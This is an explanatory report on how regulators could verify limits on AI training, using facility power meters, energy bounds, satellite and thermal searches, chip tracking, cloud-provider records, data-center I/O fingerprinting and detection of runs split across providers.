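The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%. If a power cycle lasts one second, its one-second average is the same whenever the measurement starts, so the readings don't show the cycle. A meter that filters out fast changes before taking its readings would need about 3.4 readings a second.

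Operators' existing meters may be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data center with about 83,000 GPUs. Its rack power supplies report one-second averages, and the monitoring system records them only every few seconds. A regulator would probably have to install its own meter.

### Adding up a day of evidence

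A day contains 288 five-minute windows. With a false-positive rate of 1% per window, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day. A regulator can avoid most of these false alarms by combining the windows.

Kimpson and colleagues first compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated windows of permitted work. The share of those windows that score at least as high is, very nearly, the p-value, p. They convert it to an evidence value,

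e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

and multiply these values together as new windows arrive. An ordinary window with p = 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.71, and an unusual one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, so five windows in a row with p = 0.01 would be enough.

At a site without a large training run, e averages no more than 1. If the windows are independent, the chance that the total ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the regulator monitors the site. The method raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. False alarms might be more frequent at a real site, because the same unusual background load could affect many windows.

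Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the detector still caught at least 95% of windows at 43 of them. The strongest disguise they found, a variant tested separately, hid training in 73% of windows, but evidence still accumulated against most runs that used it. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, the method caught 44% of runs with this disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For nearly all the others, waiting longer would not have helped, because the evidence against them did not grow on average.

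This disguise didn't slow the chips down, but the model learned less from each piece of text. In a test with a language model of 30 million weights, the disguised run needed 93% more compute than an open one to reach the same result. Adjusting the training settings reduced this to 81%. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for leading models, which are thousands of times larger. If it were, it would be a strong deterrent.

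All these figures are for training in which the chips work in step and each cycle lasts between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. A regulator could search for slower cycles by using longer slices.

### Lawful work with a similar rhythm

An alarm from this detector means that a large load behind the meter is repeating regularly, but that load may be lawful. A company may use synchronized batches to run a finished model over millions of documents or evaluate it on a large set of questions. Servers that only read prompts can also cycle regularly when demand is steady.

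Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads other than model training, including periodic inference and a repeating non-AI program. They gave three classifiers more information than the detector uses, such as the shape of each cycle. Every classifier still labeled at least 97% of the traces from each load as training.

The hardware itself can make power draw rise and fall in a regular cycle. On a single A100, an older data-center GPU, Kimpson and colleagues measured a cycle at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz that came from the chip's power controller. The controllers on different chips should run independently, so the combined signal from N chips should grow only with √N and be small compared with the signal from a large training run.

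Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of frequencies at which their instruments produce noise, and a regulator could keep a similar list for each data center. But it would need access to the site to make the list, and it could not detect workloads whose power use varied at a listed frequency. Batch inference is harder to list because the frequency of its power swings can change with the job. The operator could declare these jobs in advance, but the regulator would need other evidence, such as readings from a probe on some of the chips, to check the declarations. Without these measures, false alarms could add up quickly across many sites.

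### When the operator smooths its power

Some operators will remove the rhythm because it strains the grid, not to hide from regulators. A grid has to keep supply and demand balanced at every moment. NVIDIA notes that power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, and that repeated swings can stress equipment. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) warns that sudden changes in demand can cause damaging twisting vibrations in generators. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes grid-connection requirements that would limit how much a data center's load may oscillate. If such requirements become common, fewer sites will show a clear training rhythm at the utility's meter.

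Batteries can supply extra power while the chips compute and recharge while the chips communicate. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) considers large batteries that serve a whole site. These batteries are expensive, and *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) points out that constant charging and discharging wears them out and uses capacity that the site may need for backup. The latter paper proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their peaks don't coincide. That could help a site with several similar jobs, but not a site where a single run uses nearly all the power.

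A regulator can still detect the rhythm of training by placing its meter between the battery and the chips, where the load is uneven. A meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Both options keep the meter at the level of the building or a row of racks. *EasyRider* and *Active Filter Design* instead put the smoothing equipment inside each rack, so the regulator would need to install many more meters, inside the racks.

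Moving the meter can't help if the chips themselves draw steady power. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) lists two ways to keep their power steady: software that adjusts the chips' work, and firmware that limits how quickly their power changes and how far it falls. NVIDIA's GB200 chips have firmware settings for this. Ardestani and colleagues chose software that runs extra calculations whenever a chip would otherwise be waiting. These calculations can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU, and they slowed training by less than 3%. When the team used the software on a cluster that spanned the whole Meta site, the training pulses disappeared from the power trace.

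This is the most serious problem for facility-level detection, because Meta removed the signal cheaply, at full scale and for an ordinary engineering reason. The remaining evidence would have to come from measurements closer to the chip. A fast probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's might distinguish the extra calculations from training, but this needs testing.

Partial smoothing reduces detection much less. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, power equipment that removed half of the swing near the training frequency lowered detection by at most two percentage points. When the equipment removed 90% to 100% of the swing at the most damaging frequencies, the detector still detected 45% to 63% of windows.

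### How much computing took place

If a regulator allows a site to do a limited amount of training, it needs to know how much computing took place. A rhythm in the power supply can't be used to measure this. Total energy looks more promising, because every operation uses some.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared computing could take place without making the energy total look suspicious. They assume that the meter is perfectly accurate and that the regulator has confirmed by other means that the declared work really ran. The total energy is then

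E = r_d × C_d + r_h × C_h + E_0

C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, and r_d and r_h are the average energy that each kind of operation uses. E_0 covers everything else, such as the power an idle chip draws.

The regulator doesn't know r_d exactly. It depends on the format of the numbers, their values, and the chip's voltage. To avoid accusing an honest operator, the regulator has to accept any total up to

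r_d,max × C_d + E_0,max

A dishonest operator can hide the most work if its declared operations and its overhead actually use as little energy as possible. Substituting these minimum values and rearranging gives

C_h ≤ [(r_d,max − r_d,min) × C_d + (E_0,max − E_0,min)] ÷ r_h,min

The regulator's uncertainty about the honest work therefore becomes an energy allowance for hidden work.

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Let C_max be the number of operations the chip could perform in the whole period in the declared number format, and let h be the share of that capacity the declared work uses. If hidden operations run g times as fast, the free time has room for g × (1 − h) of them, measured in units of C_max. The upper bound on hidden work, β, is the smaller of the two limits:

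β = min[s × h + b, g × (1 − h)]

where s = (r_d,max − r_d,min) ÷ r_h,min and b = (E_0,max − E_0,min) ÷ (r_h,min × C_max). More declared work provides a larger energy allowance but leaves less free time. The worst case for the regulator is where the two limits are equal, at h = (g − b) ÷ (s + g).

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on A100 GPUs. Declared work with 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Hidden work with 8-bit numbers used as little as 0.51 picojoules and could, according to the chip's specifications, run twice as fast. The overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts, and the chip's peak rate for 16-bit work is 312 trillion operations a second. This gives:

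- s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14
- b = 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312) = 0.26
- h = (2 − 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) = 0.42
- β = 2 × (1 − 0.42) = 1.16

The energy reading therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most the chip could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work could use 8-bit operations, which are faster than operations in the declared format.

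This bound is loose because it assumes the value of every quantity that most favors the cheater, and a real program may not be able to achieve all of those values at once. When Kimpson and colleagues ran real programs designed to match the energy use of honest work, the programs hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity, compared with a bound of 0.72 at the same level of declared work. Also, the hidden operations that used the least energy were multiplications by zero, which produce nothing useful. Operations in part of a real language model used at least 2.53 picojoules each, about five times as much.

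The bound falls as the regulator learns or assumes more. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| What the regulator knows or assumes | Upper bound on hidden work |
|---|---:|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work should use, from running it again on similar hardware | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the language-model test | 0.071 |
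| The chip was in use throughout, so it never had the low overhead of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The second row requires the regulator to know the chip's clock speed, but no method of checking it is ready for use against an untrusted operator. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the bound would stay near 1 if the regulator didn't know the clock speed. The third row is an assumption about what a cheater would want to compute, and the regulator can't confirm it with a power meter.

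If these bounds also applied to a cluster of 100,000 A100s, the operator could hide 10^26 operations in about 32 days with a bound of 1.16, but would need more than 20 months with a bound of 0.059. However, Kimpson and colleagues haven't worked out a bound for multiple chips, and an operator could divide its work among chips in ways that a single-chip calculation doesn't cover. The researchers also couldn't control the A100's clock speed, so the range of energy per operation could be wider than they measured.

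### Cooling and heat

A building's meter also measures the power used for cooling. At the Meta site, each main switchboard supplies about 3 megawatts, of which the planners set aside 0.3 megawatts for cooling and other mechanical equipment. Ardestani and colleagues found that this load rises in summer and sometimes briefly exceeds the planned amount.

Cooling has little effect on the search for a training rhythm. Ko and Zhu treat the cooling load as almost constant over the few seconds that matter, and a constant load adds no variation near 1 hertz. Cooling does make the energy calculation less certain, because the regulator has to allow for a wider range of overhead. If the regulator knew the cooling load at the Meta site only to within 100 kilowatts per switchboard, that margin would be enough to run about 73 GPUs and their supporting equipment on each switchboard, or about 4,400 GPUs across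 the site's 60 switchboards.

The cooling load can still provide a useful check at a known site. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the operator has to remove even if the power comes from a generator that the utility doesn't meter. If the cooling system removes much more heat than the declared electricity use could produce, after allowing for the weather, the regulator has a reason to investigate.

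Heat measurements can't show the rhythm of training because chips, metal and cooling water take time to warm up and cool down. If a 1,000-watt chip drops to 700 watts for 0.3 seconds, it gives off 90 joules less heat. That would change the temperature of one liter of water by about 0.02 °C, and the chip returns to full power before the rest of the cooling system can react. The pumps and fans therefore respond to the average load over many training steps. A thermal sensor could help show when a long run starts or stops, but the one-second training cycle is visible only in the electricity supply.

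## Finding data centers that nobody declared

A regulator can put a probe or a meter only at a site it knows about, so if an operator trains a model in an undeclared building, the regulator has to find the building first. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected country from methods that require its approval. A regulator can use satellites without that approval but usually needs it to get utility records.

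### How much power ten thousand chips need

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and about 150 megawatts with the rest of the servers and the network switches. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and electrical losses come on top. Epoch AI, a research group that catalogs AI data centers, explains in its *Methodology* that it multiplies the power of the computing equipment by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others. Ten thousand chips at an ordinary site would therefore need

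10,000 × 1.5 kW × 1.4 = 21 MW

That is enough chips for the 290-day training run described earlier.

An average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so the site would use as much electricity as roughly 17,000 homes. A factory can use far more. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that produces 100,000 tonnes a year averages 160 megawatts.

Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's data center in Texas, is one of the largest AI sites. Epoch AI estimates that each building there needs 147 megawatts, and its catalog lists the whole site as having the computing capacity of about a million H100s. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would have about a hundredth of that capacity.

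### What the electric utility knows

A load of 21 megawatts usually needs its own connection to the high-voltage grid, so the utility learns of it before the chips arrive. Once the site is running, its bills show high electricity use that hardly changes between day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that telecom exchanges, cold stores, cryptocurrency mines and factories that run continuously also have flat loads. They cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, and an estimate, probably too low, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts in 2023. Where the law allows it, a regulator could use utility records to list large, steady customers and remove the ones it can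 account for, but it would have to visit the rest.

### What illegal mines show about this method

The search for illegal cryptocurrency mines is the closest existing parallel to a field test of finding hidden computers by their electricity use. Authorities in countries such as Malaysia and Iran have found many of these mines, often because the miners were stealing power.

A utility can catch this kind of theft by comparing the energy passing through a neighborhood transformer with the total on its customers' meters. Suppose the transformer delivers 500 kilowatts on average, the meters account for 380, and the wires normally lose 25. Somebody is taking the other 95 kilowatts without paying, and inspectors only need to search the streets the transformer serves.

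The number of cryptocurrency mines raided does not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many mines escaped notice. It also overrepresents miners who steal electricity. A miner who pays the full bill creates no gap between the power measured at the transformer and the total on customers' meters, and one with a private generator never appears in the utility's records. Mining on hijacked computers creates no new site to find.

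An AI developer would have little reason to steal electricity. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, drawing 21 megawatts costs about $15 million a year. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) prices an H100 at $25,000, so 10,000 of them would cost $250 million, excluding servers and networking. Utilities' success in finding illegal cryptocurrency mines is therefore weak evidence that they would find a hidden AI site whose owner pays the electricity bill on time.

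### Estimating power from the cooling equipment

Epoch AI looks in satellite images for cooling equipment around or on top of a building, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three.

The search usually starts from a tip. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers scanned images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. If the operator had announced nothing, they would not have known which county to search. Epoch estimates that its catalog covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, since Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the US.

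Once Epoch has found a site, it estimates the power from the cooling:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the factor of 1.2 or 1.4 used above. Epoch estimates a cooling unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. It has compared these features with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

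For example, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers implies almost exactly the same capacity.

Most estimates are rougher. Product specifications imply that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. Where Epoch had another estimate to compare with, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it, but Epoch had adjusted the model using those same comparisons. Epoch expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is about 71 to 140 megawatts.

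Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes much larger errors. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, so they lack the most useful visual sign. Yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, more than in the 21-megawatt example. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

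Even a good satellite image doesn't show what the computers in a building are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says such images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. An undeclared building is a reason to inspect, but inspectors would need the chip and power measurements described earlier to determine what its computers are doing.

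### Looking for heat

Thermal images can show whether a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because its chips and cooling never stop. Epoch uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site has started operating. But a drone has to fly near the building, and a government that is hiding a site can close the airspace around it.

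Teague and colleagues consider an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100s in sealed containers on the seabed. They judge that a thermal satellite would probably not detect the water warmed by the cluster unless the sea was shallow and calm. Underwater microphones would work slightly better but might not identify the source of the noise.

Construction would be easier to see. The containers need shipyards that can build pressure hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cable. Commercial cable-laying ships carry transponders that report their position.

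Repairs are the larger obstacle to hiding a data center on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians can't walk into an underwater container to clean a connector. Teague and colleagues conclude that an operator would more likely hide a data center underground or disguise it as another kind of industrial building.

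### Smaller sites and private generators

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide them. They base this on one published classifier, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, which assumes roughly half the power per chip calculated above. By that earlier calculation, 10 megawatts could power only about 5,000 chips.

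Dividing the same chips among several buildings removes the visible signs long before it reduces the total power:

| Buildings | Chips in each | Power of each | Typical cooling equipment |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 21 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 100 | 0.21 MW | Ordinary commercial air conditioners |

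The undivided site would stand out because it needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, and few small buildings have a cooling tower. In the US, 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. But if a country had five million small commercial buildings, at that rate 150,000 of them would have a cooling tower, and analysts would have to pick out the few with unusually large towers.

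Searching for undeclared data centers that hold a hundred chips each is close to hopeless, because the world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of other commercial customers also use about as much electricity.

In Rahman's simulations, the hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP divided in this way costs about three times as much as a single cluster. The largest published run that used the same family of methods was about a twentieth of that size, so the cost for a leading model is uncertain. Rahman concludes that power and heat measurements fail when the sites are small enough, which leaves chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections. Dividing the run also requires more chips, which helps a regulator that tracks them.

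A private generator keeps a site's power use out of the utility's records but increases the heat the site gives off. If the generator turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity, it has to burn fuel at a rate of 52.5 megawatts to supply the 21 megawatts in the example. All of that energy ends up as heat, so the site gives off two and a half times as much as it would on grid power. The fuel also has to arrive by pipeline or truck.

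The generator also leaves a public record where the law requires a permit for its exhaust. Cleanview, a commercial data firm, used such permits to trace 59 data-center projects with their own power plants, and checked their progress in satellite images. These companies weren't hiding, though, and a government that built a secret site would not publish its permit.

### Following the chips

Chip sales records don't depend on the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if the known owners are hiding nothing, because a company that appears in the sales records can still keep some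 of its chips in an undeclared building.

Buyers can also resell chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.) Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000, less than half the median. Most of this evidence shows that chips went missing but not where they are now.

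Bloomberg reported on Chinese plans for data centers with 115,000 NVIDIA chips. About 70% of the computing capacity was to go into one complex in Xinjiang, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg interviewed more than a dozen people with knowledge of US investigations into chip smuggling, and TweakTown reported that none of those familiar with the investigations had known about the construction there. Bloomberg found no direct evidence of how the developers would obtain the chips, so the case shows that construction of a planned site can go unnoticed, not that investigators missed a working cluster.

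Tracking new chips is more promising than searching for old ones. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the fast memory those chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if regulators followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began.

### People who know about the site

A large data center takes many people to build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that Stargate Abilene requires a few thousand construction workers and about two years of building. Any of those workers could reveal the project, and satellites would pass over the site many times before it opened. A small site has weaker physical signs, and it also has fewer potential informants because it employs fewer people and takes less time to build.

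Nuclear inspectors have relied on outside information in a similar way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty, notes that member states gave the International Atomic Energy Agency satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. Under the draft, the US and China would each run their own intelligence effort alongside the treaty's inspectors.

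### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be hard to hide. They did not study concealment in detail, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public research suggests.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much computing China could divert before an agreement with the US without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its 80% interval, quoted in a comment under its post *Additional research for Plan A*, is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents by then, that would be 200,000 to 2.8 million.

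The estimate assumes that China begins the diversion a year before the agreement and carries it out competently, and that the US competently applies the group's recommended policies. The group's members disagreed about the question and describe their uncertainty as substantial. The estimate also concerns unambiguous evidence, and the US might have good reason to suspect a site long before it had that. Under a treaty that allowed inspections at short notice, suspicion could be enough to justify one.

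## Using cloud records and network traffic

A developer that wants to avoid notice can rent chips from a compute provider under an ordinary contract instead of using a secret building. The provider then already holds much of the evidence. Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers to learn what they record without looking at a customer's code or data.

### What the provider already holds

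| Record | Examples | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, login times | Yes, much of it |
| Rental | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Only by changing how the job runs, which probably slows it |
| Machine | Activity of each chip's cores and memory | Only by changing how the job runs, which probably slows it |

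Many providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, because they charge for it. Only some collect the machine-level readings. These are hard to get when a customer rents "bare metal", a whole machine without the provider's software on it, though the provider still controls the network.

A provider can therefore be more certain of how much computing an account bought than of who bought it.

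### How much computing the customer did

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating the size of a workload from such records. The basic formula is

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that the job actually achieves. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and achieves 40% utilization:

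10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If all of this went into one model, the run would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 but fall short of the 10^26 threshold that Rahman gives for SB 53, California's law on large AI developers.

The bill gives the number of chips and the hours almost exactly. The other two quantities are less certain. Many chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so the peak rate depends on the number format, which the bill doesn't show. If the peak of 10^15 applies to 16-bit numbers, the same rental could mean any of these totals:

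| Utilization | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| 100% | 7.8 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

No real training run reaches 100% utilization, but that row gives a ceiling that doesn't require guessing the actual figure. The provider can rule out a run of 10^26 operations only if it knows that the customer used 16-bit numbers. Counters on the chip can record operations by number format, but Heim and colleagues note that providers don't usually collect such detailed data on individual customers and would need clear terms of service to do so.

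Utilization readings can also mislead. NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool reports the share of time in which the chip was running any program. A chip can show 95% on that measure while running at 40% of its peak rate. A provider that put 95% into the formula would then get 7.4 × 10^25 instead of 3.1 × 10^25.

Experts' estimates also differ. Heim and colleagues calculate that a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Department of Commerce, estimate 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40%. These figures imply peak rates of 6.3 × 10^14 and 10^15 operations per second for the same chip, a difference of 1.6 times. A law with a compute threshold would have to specify which rate to use.

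The total covers everything the customer ran, including failed attempts, small experiments and inference. It is therefore an upper limit on any single training run. The provider can compare it with the developer's own figure, which usually comes from a different formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In the example above, experiments and restarts could easily explain the remaining 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer had reported only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the provider would have good reason to ask what the rest of the computing was for.

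### What kind of work it was

A customer who orders tens of thousands of chips on one fast network is probably planning a large training run. A company that serves a finished model doesn't need all its chips on one network, because it can run many separate copies, each on a small group of chips, and can place those groups in different data centers.

Cloud providers usually notice very large orders for computing power. Heim and Egan wrote in 2023 that renting more than 512 AI chips usually required negotiation with the provider, and that a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $350 million. The provider's sales staff would therefore know about the rental before it started, even if they didn't know its true purpose.

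Once the job is running, its network traffic provides further evidence. A large training run sends the regular bursts described earlier across the whole cluster but exchanges little data with the internet.

A service that answers users' questions has nearly the opposite pattern. It constantly exchanges small messages with many internet addresses. Traffic may drop at night, when fewer people use the service. Heavy internal traffic stays within the small group of chips that holds one copy of the model.

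Heim and Egan present these signs as early research and give no error rates. Some lawful work, such as batch inference, would be hard to distinguish from training because it has few outside connections. A provider would need the internal traffic or a classifier based on chip counters to tell them apart. Heim and colleagues also warn that the patterns will change as developers adopt new algorithms and hardware.

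### Training spread over several sites

One such change, already under way, is that training sites can exchange data less often. In standard training, sites that share a run have to exchange data after every step. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and then send only the overall change in its weights. If a site takes 100 steps between exchanges, it communicates a hundredth as often. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses adding compression, which can reduce communication by a factor of about 10,000 in total.

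DiLoCo is the best-known family of these methods. Rahman estimates that a large run using it would, in theory, need less than 100 megabits a second of bandwidth, while links inside modern data centers carry at least 400 gigabits a second.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a training method that doesn't require sites to stay synchronized. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously. A central program collects pieces of the model from whichever learners are ready, combines them and sends the result back. Because different pieces travel at different times, the traffic between sites has smaller peaks. A monitor that looks for large bursts shared by all sites could miss this kind of training.

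Chips inside each learner still work in step, so a provider that can see a site's internal traffic should recognize training there. But it would underestimate the size of the run, since it would see only one site's share.

Honest developers have a reason to use such a method, so its use is not a sign of guilt. The Google team developed it because a single broken chip can halt a whole conventional run. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, a conventional run did useful work 40% of the time, compared with 86% for a run divided among 16 learners. The team's real experiments used only thousands of chips.

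It is less clear whether these methods can produce the most capable models when the sites are far apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) left the question open. Ansari reports that at about that time, startups had trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents. By 2026, Covenant-72B had reached 72 billion. Rahman notes that the machines training it spent 94.5% of their time computing, so slow connections were no longer much of an obstacle at that size. He concludes that spreading a run over many sites weakens any rule based on cluster size.

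### Watching the edge of a data center

A cloud provider's own routers carry its customers' traffic, so it can log the volume, time and destination of each transfer without reading the contents. A regulator can't rely on those logs if it suspects the provider itself.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on every link between a data center and the outside world and calculate hashes of all the data that passes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it. The regulator would keep the hashes, while the data would stay with the operator.

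Later, the regulator picks some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared computation and checks whether the result matches. The regulator learns whether the check succeeded but doesn't see the customer's data. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber, let each side observe the device's work, so neither has to trust a processor that the other controls.

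Random checks can be efficient. If a share p of the records is false, k checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding one, however much traffic the site handles.

The device is meant to stop the operator from taking the results of hidden computing out of the building, but it would not detect the computing itself. The theory is that a secretly trained model is of little use if it stays inside. This works only if the device covers every exit, including any radio link, which requires physically inspecting the site. The operator also has to store all its traffic for as long as the agreement requires.

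Repeating a computation exactly is also difficult because AI chips can give slightly different results for the same input. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that allowing for these differences could, in the worst case, let the operator of a 200,000-GPU site smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They think engineers could close most of this loophole by making the computation exactly repeatable.

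Nobody has yet tested the complete design. A software simulation of one part handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits. Existing network equipment does similar work at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

### Splitting a run to stay below a threshold

Compute structuring means dividing a run among accounts or providers so that each part stays below a legal threshold. The name comes from banking, where structuring means splitting deposits to avoid reports to the authorities.

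Suppose a developer repeats the earlier rental at four providers, one after another, moving the partly trained model from each to the next. Each provider sees only 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the full run takes 360 days and uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over a threshold of 10^26. The developer could also use all four providers at once, but their machines would then have to exchange updates during training.

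Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe how providers could detect both forms. They assume that:

- fewer than ten providers can host the training of a leading model;
- those providers record the chips, hours and traffic of each large job;
- they verify who their customers are;
- they report large jobs to one another or to a central body;
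- a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more will be out of date.

Their method first screens each job for its total computing, its speed in FLOP per second and the bandwidth between its machines. A job that exceeds any one of three limits counts as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10^26, they suggest a screening limit of 10^24 on total computing, to also catch parts of a larger run.

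The method then adds up each customer's potential training jobs, combining jobs that ran one after another and simultaneous jobs that exchanged more than a set amount of data. The customer is due for inspection if the combined total exceeds the legal threshold or the combined speed exceeds a limit.

The speed limit does much of the work. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a leading model would take at least three years to train. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that means

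10^26 ÷ 9.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per second

In the four-provider example, each rental runs at 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, almost four times the limit. Any of the four providers could flag the customer without knowing about the other three rentals.

However, the same limit would flag every customer that used more than about 2,600 of these chips, including companies that only serve finished models. Seferis and Fist accept this because few companies rent that many, and because they consider an unnecessary inspection better than a missed training run. They argue case by case that the method would work but did not test it on real or simulated records, so it has no measured detection rate or false-positive rate.

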